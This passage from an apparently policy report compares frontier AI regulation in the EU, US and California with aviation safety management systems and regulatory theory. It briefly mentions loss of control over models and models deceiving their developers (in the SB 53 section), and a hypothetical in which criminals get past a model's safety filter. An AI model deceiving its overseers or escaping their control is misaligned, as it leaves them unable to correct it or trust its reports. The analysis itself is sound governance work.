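More technical rules could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. Companies that follow these standards gain a legal presumption of compliance. Article 40 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) obliges the Commission to request standards for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers particular sensitive uses. It extends this duty to general-purpose models only "as applicable". The Act therefore allows for a technical standard for frontier models, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes the standards in preparation as a way to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

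Even those standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must then review them before it can give them legal effect. The EU has meanwhile postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

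It did not postpone the rules for frontier models. Those rules are now enforceable, but no harmonised standard specifies their technical content, so a developer's own framework supplies much of what a certification basis would supply in aviation.

### Before release and after it

A developer that has signed the Code can release a model without the agreement of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for the FAA's finding. The developer has to send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and the office can ask questions about it. The full report may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly provides an interim report that justifies the release.

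The Code normally requires independent evaluators to test the model as well. If a developer searches early but finds no qualified evaluator, it may proceed as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

The American order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objections, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before sale. But the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

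The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". This resembles certification, but the threshold only identifies models the government wants to examine, and a developer whose model crosses it can still release it. A manufacturer can read Part 25 before it starts a design, whereas a developer learns about the NSA's assessments only as the agencies see fit. The rest of the scheme was also hard to examine from outside. The agencies had 60 days to design it, and more than five weeks after that deadline, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking Trump to publish it.

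Voluntary testing can still catch dangers that a developer missed. According to PPC Land, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects leading American developers to take part, if only to forestall stricter rules. Craig McDonogh, a consultant, objects that careful companies will join while careless ones stay out and face no consequences. If both are right, the scheme would work best while only a few cooperative companies can build such models, and Ferren expects others to reproduce the models' abilities soon.

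Europe has much stronger powers after a model is released. According to the European Commission, since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, The Next Web reports.

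This is a baseline because it binds even developers that never signed the Code. It is uncertain how much the AI Office will use it. Officials describe "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as their first choice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. A recall also can't retrieve copies of a model that the public has already downloaded, whereas an airworthiness directive binds everyone who flies the aircraft.

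It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. LawAI explains that the Act essentially applies to models on the EU market, though there are arguments for a broader reading. This matters because unreleased models can also do damage, as the test-environment incidents of 2026 showed. LawAI also finds a gap in incident reporting. The Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and lawyers appear to take "property" to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

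California's reporting duty has a higher threshold. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's parameters, or its own loss of control over the model, only if death or injury results. Another category of reportable incident starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and the developer has to judge whether it does. Reports can be short, and the law does not let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they choose which assessments to conduct, so a company that examines the risk less closely has less to report. The state's ability to verify what developers report is therefore still weak, although its Department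 of Justice can use its general investigative powers.

General law covers some of what frontier AI rules leave out. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under statutes that long predate frontier models. People harmed by a product may also be able to sue its maker. These laws apply regardless of a company's framework, and the prospect of a trial may make managers more careful. But they mostly take effect after harm has occurred, and the main American hacking statute is written for intentional conduct, so it is hard to apply when a model breaks into a system by mistake.

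### Audits under the White House accord

In December 2026 the White House and the signatories set deadlines for the accord. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

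The dates also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The White House calls these "minimum internal standards", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so one company's minimum may differ from another's. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which might eventually fix this.

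Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and independent review of the auditors' work.

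Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and stricter qualifications for auditors would probably bring it business. The description of the accord is still accurate, and the European Code, by Samwald and colleagues, shows that the gap can be filled. The Code requires external evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach their conclusions free from its control. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and proper information security, and the developer has to explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office.

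Better auditors would solve only part of the problem. A financial auditor applies accounting rules that the client didn't write. An auditor under the accord can check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but if the company set its aims too low, even a competent and independent auditor may have no agreed grounds for failing it.

### One hazard under the AI rules

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can uncover thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. This ability can help both defenders trying to fix flaws and attackers trying to exploit them. Suppose another developer has trained a similar model, and that this developer has signed the Code and the accord, takes part in the American testing scheme and wants to manage the risk honestly.

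Hazard identification is the easiest step because many of the hazards are already listed in the rules. For example, the Code's description of cyber risk mentions "automated vulnerability discovery". The developer still has to write its own scenarios of how an attack might unfold.

Next the developer tests the model. Under the Code, the tests must be at least state of the art, and the testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios would be. But the Code doesn't prescribe a task or a pass mark, so the developer has to decide which software to test on, what counts as a serious vulnerability, and whether finding a flaw is enough or the model must also turn it into a working attack. The developer also has to decide whether the product is the model alone or the system around it. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations warns, in PPC Land's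 report, that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent weapon inside an automated system with access to real networks. The Code directs developers to test with the tools they expect customers to have. This helps, but customers may build things that nobody expected.

The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It chooses the scale, and may express the result as a word such as "moderate", a cell in a risk matrix or a range of damage in euros. Much of the risk depends on facts outside the developer's control. Ferren observes that finding vulnerabilities is often easier than getting everyone to patch them, so the same model could be a small risk to a well-run bank and a large one to a water treatment plant.

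The next step is to decide whether the risk is acceptable. An aircraft engineer would look up the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, but an AI developer has no such limit to consult. It might refuse to offer general access to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in a major operating system. A competitor might restrict access only if the model can do this at lower cost than a team of professionals. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies could write a respectable justification. If the NSA designates the model as covered, the developer learns that the government takes the capability seriously, but it still has to decide for itself whether to accept the risk.

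If the developer finds the risk unacceptable without further controls, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or restrict access to vetted users. The Code gives all three as examples. The controls must be "sufficiently robust" against people who try to get around them, but the developer judges whether a filter that stops 99% of such attempts is sufficient. The developer also chooses the users, because no authority licenses security researchers to operate such a model as the FAA licenses pilots. The government may help select the first partners. To protect the model from theft, by contrast, the developer can work through the Code's list.

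Before release, outside evaluators test the model, and the government has 30 days to test it too. If the government's testers are alarmed, they can argue with the developer and perhaps its board, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. The AI Office receives its report, and the model goes on sale.

Some months later, criminals get past the filter and use the model to steal customer records from a retailer. Nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, so the developer probably doesn't have to report it to California. If the breach is serious, the Code requires the developer to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The AI Office can then require a stronger filter or restrict sales of the model in Europe, and it will have to decide for itself how strong the filter should have been.

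## What regulatory theory predicts

Scholars have worked out when a government should expect management-based regulation to succeed. Their conditions can help test the three positions on frontier AI: that an SMS needs a baseline layer, that it can replace one, and that it can come first and help build one. The theory is based mostly on factories, so some of its conditions fit AI better than others.

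### When to leave the method to the firm

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing results, some of which affect other people. Management-based regulation governs how the firm plans, prescriptive rules govern how it acts, and performance-based rules govern the results.

Limits on results work only if the regulator can measure those results, or something closely correlated with them, at a reasonable cost. Prescriptive rules work best if firms resemble one another and change slowly, because one remedy then suits them all. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring firms to plan, since each firm knows its own operations better than an inspector could. In food safety, one of their examples, even companies that make comparable fruit juice have different suppliers, techniques and buildings, and perishable food sometimes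 has to leave the factory before the laboratory results arrive.

The results of regulating frontier AI are clearly hard to measure. The worst outcomes would be rare and catastrophic, so a regulator can't wait for them to happen and then count them.

It is less clear that frontier developers vary too much for common rules to work. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based regulation for AI because the technology is too diverse and changes too fast for common rules. It points out that a ban on using race as an input may not stop a model from discriminating by zip code. But the paper covers all of AI, including cancer screening, self-driving cars and film recommendations. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) counts only a handful of companies that develop frontier systems, and these companies build broadly similar products.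 However, customers use a model in different ways, and the model itself changes from one year to the next.

Coglianese and Lazer treat change over time as another reason to avoid prescriptive rules, but it is a different problem from variety among firms. A regulator that could revise its rules every few months might keep up with changes at a few similar companies, but it still could not write one rule that fit thousands of different factories.

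### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Even where the conditions favour management-based regulation, it can fail if firms have little to gain from it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm decides whether to plan, which means searching for hazards and remedies, and then whether to carry out the plan. Which steps the government has to enforce depends on which ones the firm would find worthwhile anyway.

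| Planning pays for the firm | Carrying out the plan pays for the firm | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Implementation |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on what the second row describes. It requires firms to plan how to use fewer of these chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because buying fewer chemicals often saves money.

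Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is the most common. Frontier AI probably belongs there too, since Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make developers underinvest in safety. But this may vary by risk. A developer has its own reason to prevent the theft of its model, but it loses revenue by refusing to sell a dangerous capability. The European Code is most specific about security, even though that is where the developer's interests are already closest to the public's. There is still a reason for rules on theft, because a developer bears only part of the damage if criminals use its stolen model.

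Enforcement can also discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a safety measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value becomes:

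(0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The firm now prefers not to look, even if looking is free. To change that, the regulator needs an expected penalty of more than $100,000 for failing to plan. If inspectors catch only one evasion in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 million.

Inspectors can easily notice a missing plan, but a shallow one may look much like a thorough one. If they can't tell the two apart, the expected penalty for a shallow plan is close to zero, however large the maximum fine. An AI developer that tests thoroughly for a dangerous capability may find one and then have to pay for safeguards, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly. Coglianese and Lazer add that the hazards only a firm's own experts would find are often the easiest for it to hide.

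American meat inspection illustrates the difficulty of judging safety plans that companies write for themselves. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat plants to analyse their own hazards and follow a plan to control them. The department already had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review all the plans. When the department examined 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42.

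Yet the share of meat samples with *Salmonella* fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product, which suggests that even poor planning may do some good. But the department had also set limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so one of the better-known successes of management-based regulation had a baseline layer too. Comparing samples from before and after can't separate the effect of the plans from the effect of the limits.

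### Does an SMS need a baseline layer?

The case for necessity runs as follows:

1. Developers profit from releasing models whose risks fall largely on other people.
2. Under an SMS alone, a developer writes its own acceptance criterion and may rewrite it.
3. A developer in that position can always find a criterion that its most profitable model passes.
4. Only a baseline layer can supply a criterion that the developer can't rewrite.
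5. Therefore, an SMS without a baseline layer can't reliably stop a dangerous release.

The claim that a developer can always find a suitable criterion is too strong if it means that an SMS alone could never give a firm reason to stop. A developer that sets a measurable threshold before training a model doesn't yet know whether the model will cross it. If the model does, the developer has clearly met its own criterion for stopping, and managers may respect that, if only to avoid embarrassment.

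But the same managers can move the threshold. They may be right to, since a threshold written a year earlier may rest on a mistake about what was dangerous. Outsiders, though, can't easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one. An SMS alone can therefore lead a firm to decide to stop, but it can't make the firm keep to that decision.

A safety case could make convenient changes harder to defend. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that it must show that a developer followed its safety framework and also justify the framework itself, including why models below its thresholds are safe enough. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so they only have to find a serious flaw in the argument, not prove that the model is dangerous.

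This helps only if somebody outside the company decides what "safe enough" means. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A developer that sets this threshold itself can choose a convenient number. If a government sets it and can refuse a release, the developer faces an external criterion, even without design standards as detailed as those in Part 25. The necessity argument therefore supports some outside power over model releases, but it doesn't establish that an SMS needs everything that underlies it in aviation.

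Defenders of a fuller baseline can reasonably reply that a numerical limit alone achieves little. Nobody can observe a yearly probability of one in 10 million, so the developer would have to estimate it and could adjust the estimate to meet the limit. The FAA, by contrast, combines its limits with accepted means of compliance and can draw on long experience of how components fail. This reply works well against numerical limits but is weaker against a rule such as "no general release if outside testers can get the model to perform any task on this list". A developer couldn't pass that test by revising an estimate, though the list might predict catastrophe poorly.

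A licence is one way to give a government the power to refuse. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for enforced safety standards, because they thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, which a developer would keep only while it met the standards. They also considered licensing development, since a model can be stolen or used internally before release. For comparison, they noted that even experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate and fly under restrictions.

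Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for AI that could cause large-scale harm, and only where other approaches look inadequate. They feared that licensing the systems of 2023 would be excessive. That judgement needs revisiting now that a model can find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, but they never argued that every AI developer needs a baseline layer from the start.

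### Can an SMS replace the baseline layer?

The case for substitution accepts that outside control is useful but holds that inspection of the SMS can provide it:

1. Nobody can yet write good technical rules for most of what makes a frontier model safe.
2. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does.
3. A developer that must plan will use this knowledge to reduce risk to a level the public would accept, because inspectors can tell when it hasn't.
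4. Therefore, an inspected SMS can do the work of a baseline layer.

Coglianese and Crum come close to this position. They would allow specific rules for well-understood problems, such as a rule requiring chatbots to direct users who ask about methods of self-harm to a crisis line. For riskier AI, they suggest more frequent monitoring, or even requiring the regulator to approve the firm's plan. They concede that good results are "never guaranteed".

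The weak point is the claim that developers can find the risks and inspectors can check their work. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based regulation of AI makes three unsafe assumptions: that people can list the risks in advance, that causes are stable enough to predict, and that controls don't fundamentally change how the system behaves. The criticism is aimed at governments, but moving risk assessment to companies doesn't remove these assumptions, because a developer that fills in a risk matrix makes them too.

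Requiring firms to plan helps when they know things the regulator doesn't. A meat inspector may not know that a particular machine is hard to clean, but the people who run it do, and they can use that knowledge in their plan. Frontier developers also know things that regulators don't, such as the results of unpublished tests. But other facts are unknown to everyone, and a duty to plan can't draw out knowledge that the firm doesn't have. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems much more dangerous than those of 2024.

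Supporters of substitution can answer that an SMS doesn't need complete knowledge at the start, because it obliges the developer to keep looking for hazards, and a developer can change a safeguard much faster than a government can change a rule. Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based regulation may be the only practical option where harms are hidden or hard to define. This is a strong argument for having an SMS, especially for hazards with early warning signs, such as the difficult landings that pilots report before anyone crashes. The argument is weaker if the first clear sign is a catastrophe. It also shows only that an SMS may do better than fixed rules, and the best available method may still leave more risk than the public would accept.

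Schuett and colleagues assume that judging a company's safety practices is significantly easier than specifying them. But Coglianese and Lazer end by warning that the conditions that prevent a government from writing rules may also make it hard for inspectors to recognise good management.

Both can be right about different parts of an assessment. An inspector who couldn't design a better system can often still see that a test was too easy, that a conclusion doesn't follow, or that a promised filter isn't running. Noticing a hazard that the developer left out is much harder, and may take as much insight as finding it in the first place. The reviewers of the 47 meat plants could recognise an incomplete analysis partly because microbiologists already knew much about how meat becomes contaminated. AI inspectors have no comparable body of knowledge.

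AI regulators do have one advantage, which is that there are few companies to inspect. The Department of Agriculture oversaw roughly 5,000 meat plants, while an AI regulator could study each frontier developer closely. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. This would make it much harder for a developer to hide a known hazard, though it wouldn't reveal one that neither the developer nor the regulator had thought of.

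### Can an SMS come first?

The case for sequencing treats this lack of knowledge as temporary:

1. Nobody can yet write good rules for most frontier AI safety practices.
2. Developers that work under broad principles and close oversight will learn which practices succeed.
3. Somebody will turn what they learn into binding rules before the risks become unacceptable.
4. Therefore, governments should begin with principles and an SMS, and build the baseline layer from experience.

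Schuett and colleagues give the fullest account of when to regulate by principles and when by rules. A principle might require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, while a rule might specify the exact protocol for testing a model. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to comply with the wording without improving safety. Schuett and colleagues examined nine safety practices from a British government list, asking how well people understand each risk, whether anyone knows what would reduce it, and who could write a rule. They concluded that most requirements should stay abstract for now, although governments could already specify some details, such as what information developers must report.

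*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends a similar approach for Britain, with a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, co-wrote both works, so this isn't independent support. He also co-wrote the earlier case for standards and licensing and the paper on safety cases.

The step most open to doubt is whether the rules will arrive. Anderljung and colleagues described a path in 2023 in which developers try out safety practices with help from academics and civil society, and the successful ones become best practice, then national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. But legislatures are slow. Standards bodies can be slow too, and industry may dominate them. Regulators can often act faster, but they lack expertise and depend on companies for information.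 Schuett and colleagues find that none of the three is currently well placed to specify the details of policies that set capability thresholds, which are the nearest thing in AI to an acceptance criterion. They want governments to build up regulators' expertise urgently, so regulators are the most likely to write the rules in the long run.

It is also unclear when the rules would come. Schuett and colleagues expect them as best practices emerge and regulators become more capable, but they give no date and no test for when either has happened. Developers may not want the rules soon. A company that shows an expensive safeguard works may help the government make it compulsory, so it has the same reason not to look for one as the firm in Coglianese and Lazer's example.

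The best answer to this is that a rule also binds competitors. A developer that already pays for an expensive safeguard would benefit if its rivals had to pay for it too, so it has a reason to publish its evidence and lobby for a rule, as early aviation businesses lobbied for federal standards. This motive is plausible, but it applies only to safeguards that at least one influential company has adopted, and it gives no company a reason to reveal a safeguard that all of them would rather avoid.

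Other industries mostly moved in the opposite direction. American nuclear regulators began with specific rules and turned towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still seemed too burdensome. Buhl and colleagues describe how safety cases spread in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents led people to question design rules. Aviation kept its existing rules and added SMS. In all these industries, regulators and companies had years of experience with specific rules before they adopted more flexible methods.

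This doesn't prove that the reverse order would fail. Nuclear regulators could start with rules because the US military had developed the technology, so the government initially knew more than industry, whereas AI companies know more than the government. Aviation offers a small precedent for moving from cases to rules, since some of the FAA's special conditions for individual aircraft later became general standards. But the FAA could refuse a certificate throughout. A government that starts with principles alone lacks that protection while it learns, unless it takes the power to refuse a release before it knows how to write the rules.

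### What theory cannot settle

Theories of regulation compare ways to reach a goal that somebody has already chosen. Coglianese and Lazer explicitly take the purpose of a regulation as given. The goal for frontier AI is still undecided, and a government cannot derive it from economics or the study of regulation.

Theory also doesn't predict how often inspectors would catch a shallow risk assessment, though much of the disagreement depends on this rate. If they caught nearly all of them, an inspected SMS might provide much of the protection of a baseline layer. If they caught very few, large fines would make little difference and the case for external limits would be much stronger. If their success rate rose quickly with practice, it would make sense to start with an SMS and add rules later. Catastrophes are too rare to use for estimating the rate, but a regulator could measure part of it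 by giving inspectors assessments with deliberate omissions and counting how many omissions they notice.

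## Studies of whether safety management systems reduce accidents

Researchers have compared companies with and without an SMS, mostly in manufacturing, and several studies found fewer injuries at those with one. There is much less evidence on whether an SMS prevents disasters such as airline crashes, partly because they are so rare.

### The Australian review

The most thorough review of this research is *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012). The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates transport accidents, published it after Australian regulators had begun requiring a safety management system (SMS) in aviation, shipping and rail. Thomas searched seven databases for peer-reviewed articles that tested an SMS, or part of one, against a numerical measure of safety, and kept 37 of the 2,009 articles the search returned.

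Only 19 of the 37 studies used objective measures, such as injury records or observed behaviour. The other 18 relied on what employees and managers reported about safety, usually in a survey that asked about both the SMS and its results. People who like their employer may rate both highly, so the two can appear linked even if neither affects the other.

Of the 19 objective studies, 15 concerned workplace injuries, and most of these found some benefit. Italian manufacturers with an SMS averaged 7.03 accidents a year, compared with 15.05 for those without. Paint manufacturers in Taiwan and chemical companies in India also had better safety records if their SMS was certified. But these companies chose to adopt an SMS, and well-run companies are probably more likely both to adopt one and to avoid accidents, so some of the difference is probably due to good management rather than the SMS.

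Random assignment would solve this problem, and one study used it at 15 American manufacturing sites. The programme it tested got workers more involved in safety, but the researchers didn't report whether it reduced injuries.

Only four of the objective studies dealt with rare catastrophes. One tested a standard tool for auditing safety management at hazardous industrial sites in Europe. The audit scores did not predict releases of dangerous substances or injuries that caused lost working time, though they did predict self-reported accident rates to some extent. This weakens the case for replacing a baseline layer with an inspected SMS, but a study of one tool from the 1990s is not conclusive. Another study, of American industry, found only weak evidence that a company's everyday injury rate predicted its catastrophic accidents. The encouraging results from factories may therefore be weak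 evidence that an SMS prevents disasters.

Three of the 37 studies were about aviation, and none of them measured accident rates. One surveyed maintenance errors in Australia, another examined which parts of an airline's SMS influence the others, and the last found that employees in the United Arab Emirates had better attitudes towards unsafe acts when their organisation had an SMS. Thomas found no suitable studies of railways.

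The review's summary states that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents" in high-risk industries, but its discussion concludes that even the most recent research can't adequately answer the question. The discussion's conclusion better fits the evidence on catastrophes, because the summary relies largely on studies of workplace injuries. An earlier review, from 2007, kept 13 of more than 4,000 papers and found too little evidence to recommend for or against an SMS.

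Thomas partly defends the regulators who went ahead anyway, arguing that parachutes have never been tested in a randomised trial and that nobody needs a trial to know that a company should investigate its accidents to avoid repeating them. This is convincing for accident investigation but less so for a whole SMS. As Thomas also points out, companies limit what they spend on safety, so each new required activity can take effort away from the ones that matter most, and researchers don't agree on which those are.

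A 2006 review of SMS in high-risk industries found that accidents had fallen less than expected, and reported that most practitioners blamed companies for not adopting "effective" systems. They may be right. In Canadian parliamentary testimony on railway safety, published on openparliament.ca, a witness said that an SMS needs a mature safety culture behind it and that some organisations care only about getting around the rules. But if people call an SMS effective only when accidents fall, no accident record can be evidence against the claim that effective systems reduce accidents. To test that claim, someone has to judge the quality of each system before the results come in, as the European auditors tried to do.

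The review prompted Darby to ask, in *SMS Under the Microscope* (2013), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, whether the concept had been "oversold". Later Australian research has taken other approaches. NRSPP's *Precis of SMS Trucks Findings* (2018) describes a project that compared trucking companies with good and bad crash records to look for management practices that distinguished them. Trucks crash often enough for such a comparison, although a company with few crashes may also have easier routes or better luck. In aviation, the ATSB is looking for common deficiencies through its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, after several investigations found significant problems in how operators used their systems. A list of deficiencies should help airlines improve their systems, but it won't show how many accidents those systems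 prevent.

### How the FAA estimated the benefits

Without good studies, the FAA reviewed past accidents to judge which ones an SMS could have mitigated. In the proposal for its airline rule, published in the Federal Register (2010), it identified 172 such airline accidents over ten years. After receiving comments, it cut the number to 123.

| | 2010 proposal | 2015 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
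| Companies covered | Airlines | Airlines | Charter and air-tour operators, manufacturers |
| Accidents an SMS might have mitigated | 172 | 123 | 39 involving operators, 11 involving design or production |
| Years of accidents reviewed | 2001–2010 | 2001–2010 | 2015–2019 |
| Estimated benefits | $1,143 million over 20 years | $205–472 million over 10 years | No figure |
| Estimated costs, without the cost of fixing hazards | $711 million over 20 years | $224 million over 10 years | $47 million a year |

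In the proposal, the FAA explains its reasoning for two accidents. In January 2003 an Air Midwest flight crashed just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 21 people, because mechanics had set up its elevator controls incorrectly. The airline had outsourced the maintenance. The FAA argues that with an SMS, the airline's managers would have analysed the plan to outsource beforehand and noticed that the facility was not a certified repair station and so lacked the controls that come with certification. They might then have hired a certified station, or sent more of their own experienced staff to watch the work.

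In this example, the SMS relies on baseline certification. If no authority certified repair stations, the managers would have had neither an obvious warning sign nor the simplest remedy, though they could still have sent their own staff.

The other example is a Comair flight that took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, killing 49 people. The crew had not followed standard procedures. The FAA thinks that audits of crews in flight, or confidential reports from employees, might have revealed a wider problem in time for the airline to improve its checklists and training. Again, the SMS would have worked partly by showing that people were not following existing procedures.

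The FAA estimated that the 2015 rule would produce benefits of $105 million to $242 million and cost $135 million, with future amounts discounted at 7% a year. At the low end of that range, the costs exceed the benefits. The cost estimate leaves out what airlines spend on fixing the hazards they find, although the benefits depend on those fixes. One operator, Phoenix Air Group, later told the FAA that its fixes had cost anything from nothing to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

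For the 2024 rule, the FAA needed three quantities: the harm that accidents cause each year, the share of that harm an SMS could address, and the probability that an SMS would prevent it. The FAA had data on the harm and estimated the share by reading accident reports, but it called the probability "uncertain" and gave no total.

The rule costs charter and air-tour operators about $42 million a year. In 2015 the FAA valued each life saved at $8.9 million, in 2010 dollars, so by a rough calculation the rule would have to prevent about five of the roughly 27 deaths a year in these operations to cover those costs. The number would be lower if the rule also prevented injuries and damage, and higher if fixing the hazards were expensive. An SMS might plausibly prevent that many deaths, but the accident reports can't show that it would.

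Some commenters asked whether any studies showed an effect on accident rates. The agency replied that it "acknowledges the lack of studies documenting reduced accident rates under SMS". That same week, the NTSB (2024) welcomed the rule, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it would require more operators to use "proven strategies". The board bases its confidence on its investigations, which it says have consistently shown the need for an SMS. Investigators are well placed to see what went wrong at a company that had a crash, but they have less reason to visit companies with no SMS and no accidents, and any estimate of the effect has to include those companies too.

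One crash on the FAA's list of accidents that an SMS could have prevented also shows why it matters what counts as having an SMS. The helicopter crash killed nine people in Calabasas, California, in 2020. The operator had an SMS, but investigators named the lack of use and oversight of that system as a contributing factor.

### Accident rates before the SMS rules

Flying became much safer before most SMS rules took effect. According to the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, Western-built airliners had about one major crash per three million flights worldwide in 2011, roughly a third of the 2001 rate. US airlines had until 2018 to put an SMS in place, but in 2010 the FAA said the US accident rate had fallen substantially over the previous decade. It credited a growing body of regulations, its own oversight and voluntary safety programmes.

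Airlines were using parts of an SMS long before the law required a complete one, so SMS practices may have contributed to the earlier safety gains along with the baseline layer. The Federal Register proposal reports that by September 2010 about two-thirds of the 90 airlines the rule would cover had a programme for employees to report safety problems. Forty-one of them systematically analysed data from their flights, including 22 of the 30 airlines with more than 50 aircraft. AIN's *FAA Releases Final Rule Requiring Airline Safety Systems* (2015) reports that by the time of the final rule, more than 90% of American airlines shared some data with the FAA or took part in a voluntary SMS programme. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FAA Final Rule Requires Safety Management System for Airlines* (2015) describes the rule as building on programmes that many airlines already used.

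A comparison of accident rates before and after the rule would therefore mostly compare airlines that had much of an SMS with airlines that had a complete one. The baseline layer was also changing in those years, so even a sharp fall in accidents after 2018 would have been hard to attribute to the SMS rather than to new technical standards or better aircraft. To separate these effects, a researcher would need similar airlines that received one change without the others.

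### Why a perfect record proves little

Suppose an airline would expect two fatal accidents over some long period at its current level of risk. It introduces an SMS and has none. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of having none when the expected number is λ is:

P(0) = e^(−λ)

Under a Poisson model with two expected accidents (λ = 2), the airline would have none about 13.5% of the time even if the SMS did nothing.

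If the SMS halved the risk, the expected number would be one, and the probability of a perfect record would rise to about 37%. The perfect record is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely with a very successful SMS as with a useless one. This is some evidence for the SMS, but not enough to outweigh good reasons for doubt.

The airline would have to fly long enough to expect at least three accidents before the probability of a perfect record by luck fell below 5%. At the worldwide rate for 2011, that means about nine million flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would need almost 25 years, during which it would probably replace most of its aircraft, pilots and managers.

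In a comment on the 2024 rule, Aviation Safety Solutions told the FAA that operators at the highest stage of an international standard for business aviation had not had a fatal accident in 20 years. The FAA couldn't confirm this. Even if it is true, its value as evidence depends on how many fatal accidents those operators would otherwise have had, which depends on how much they flew.

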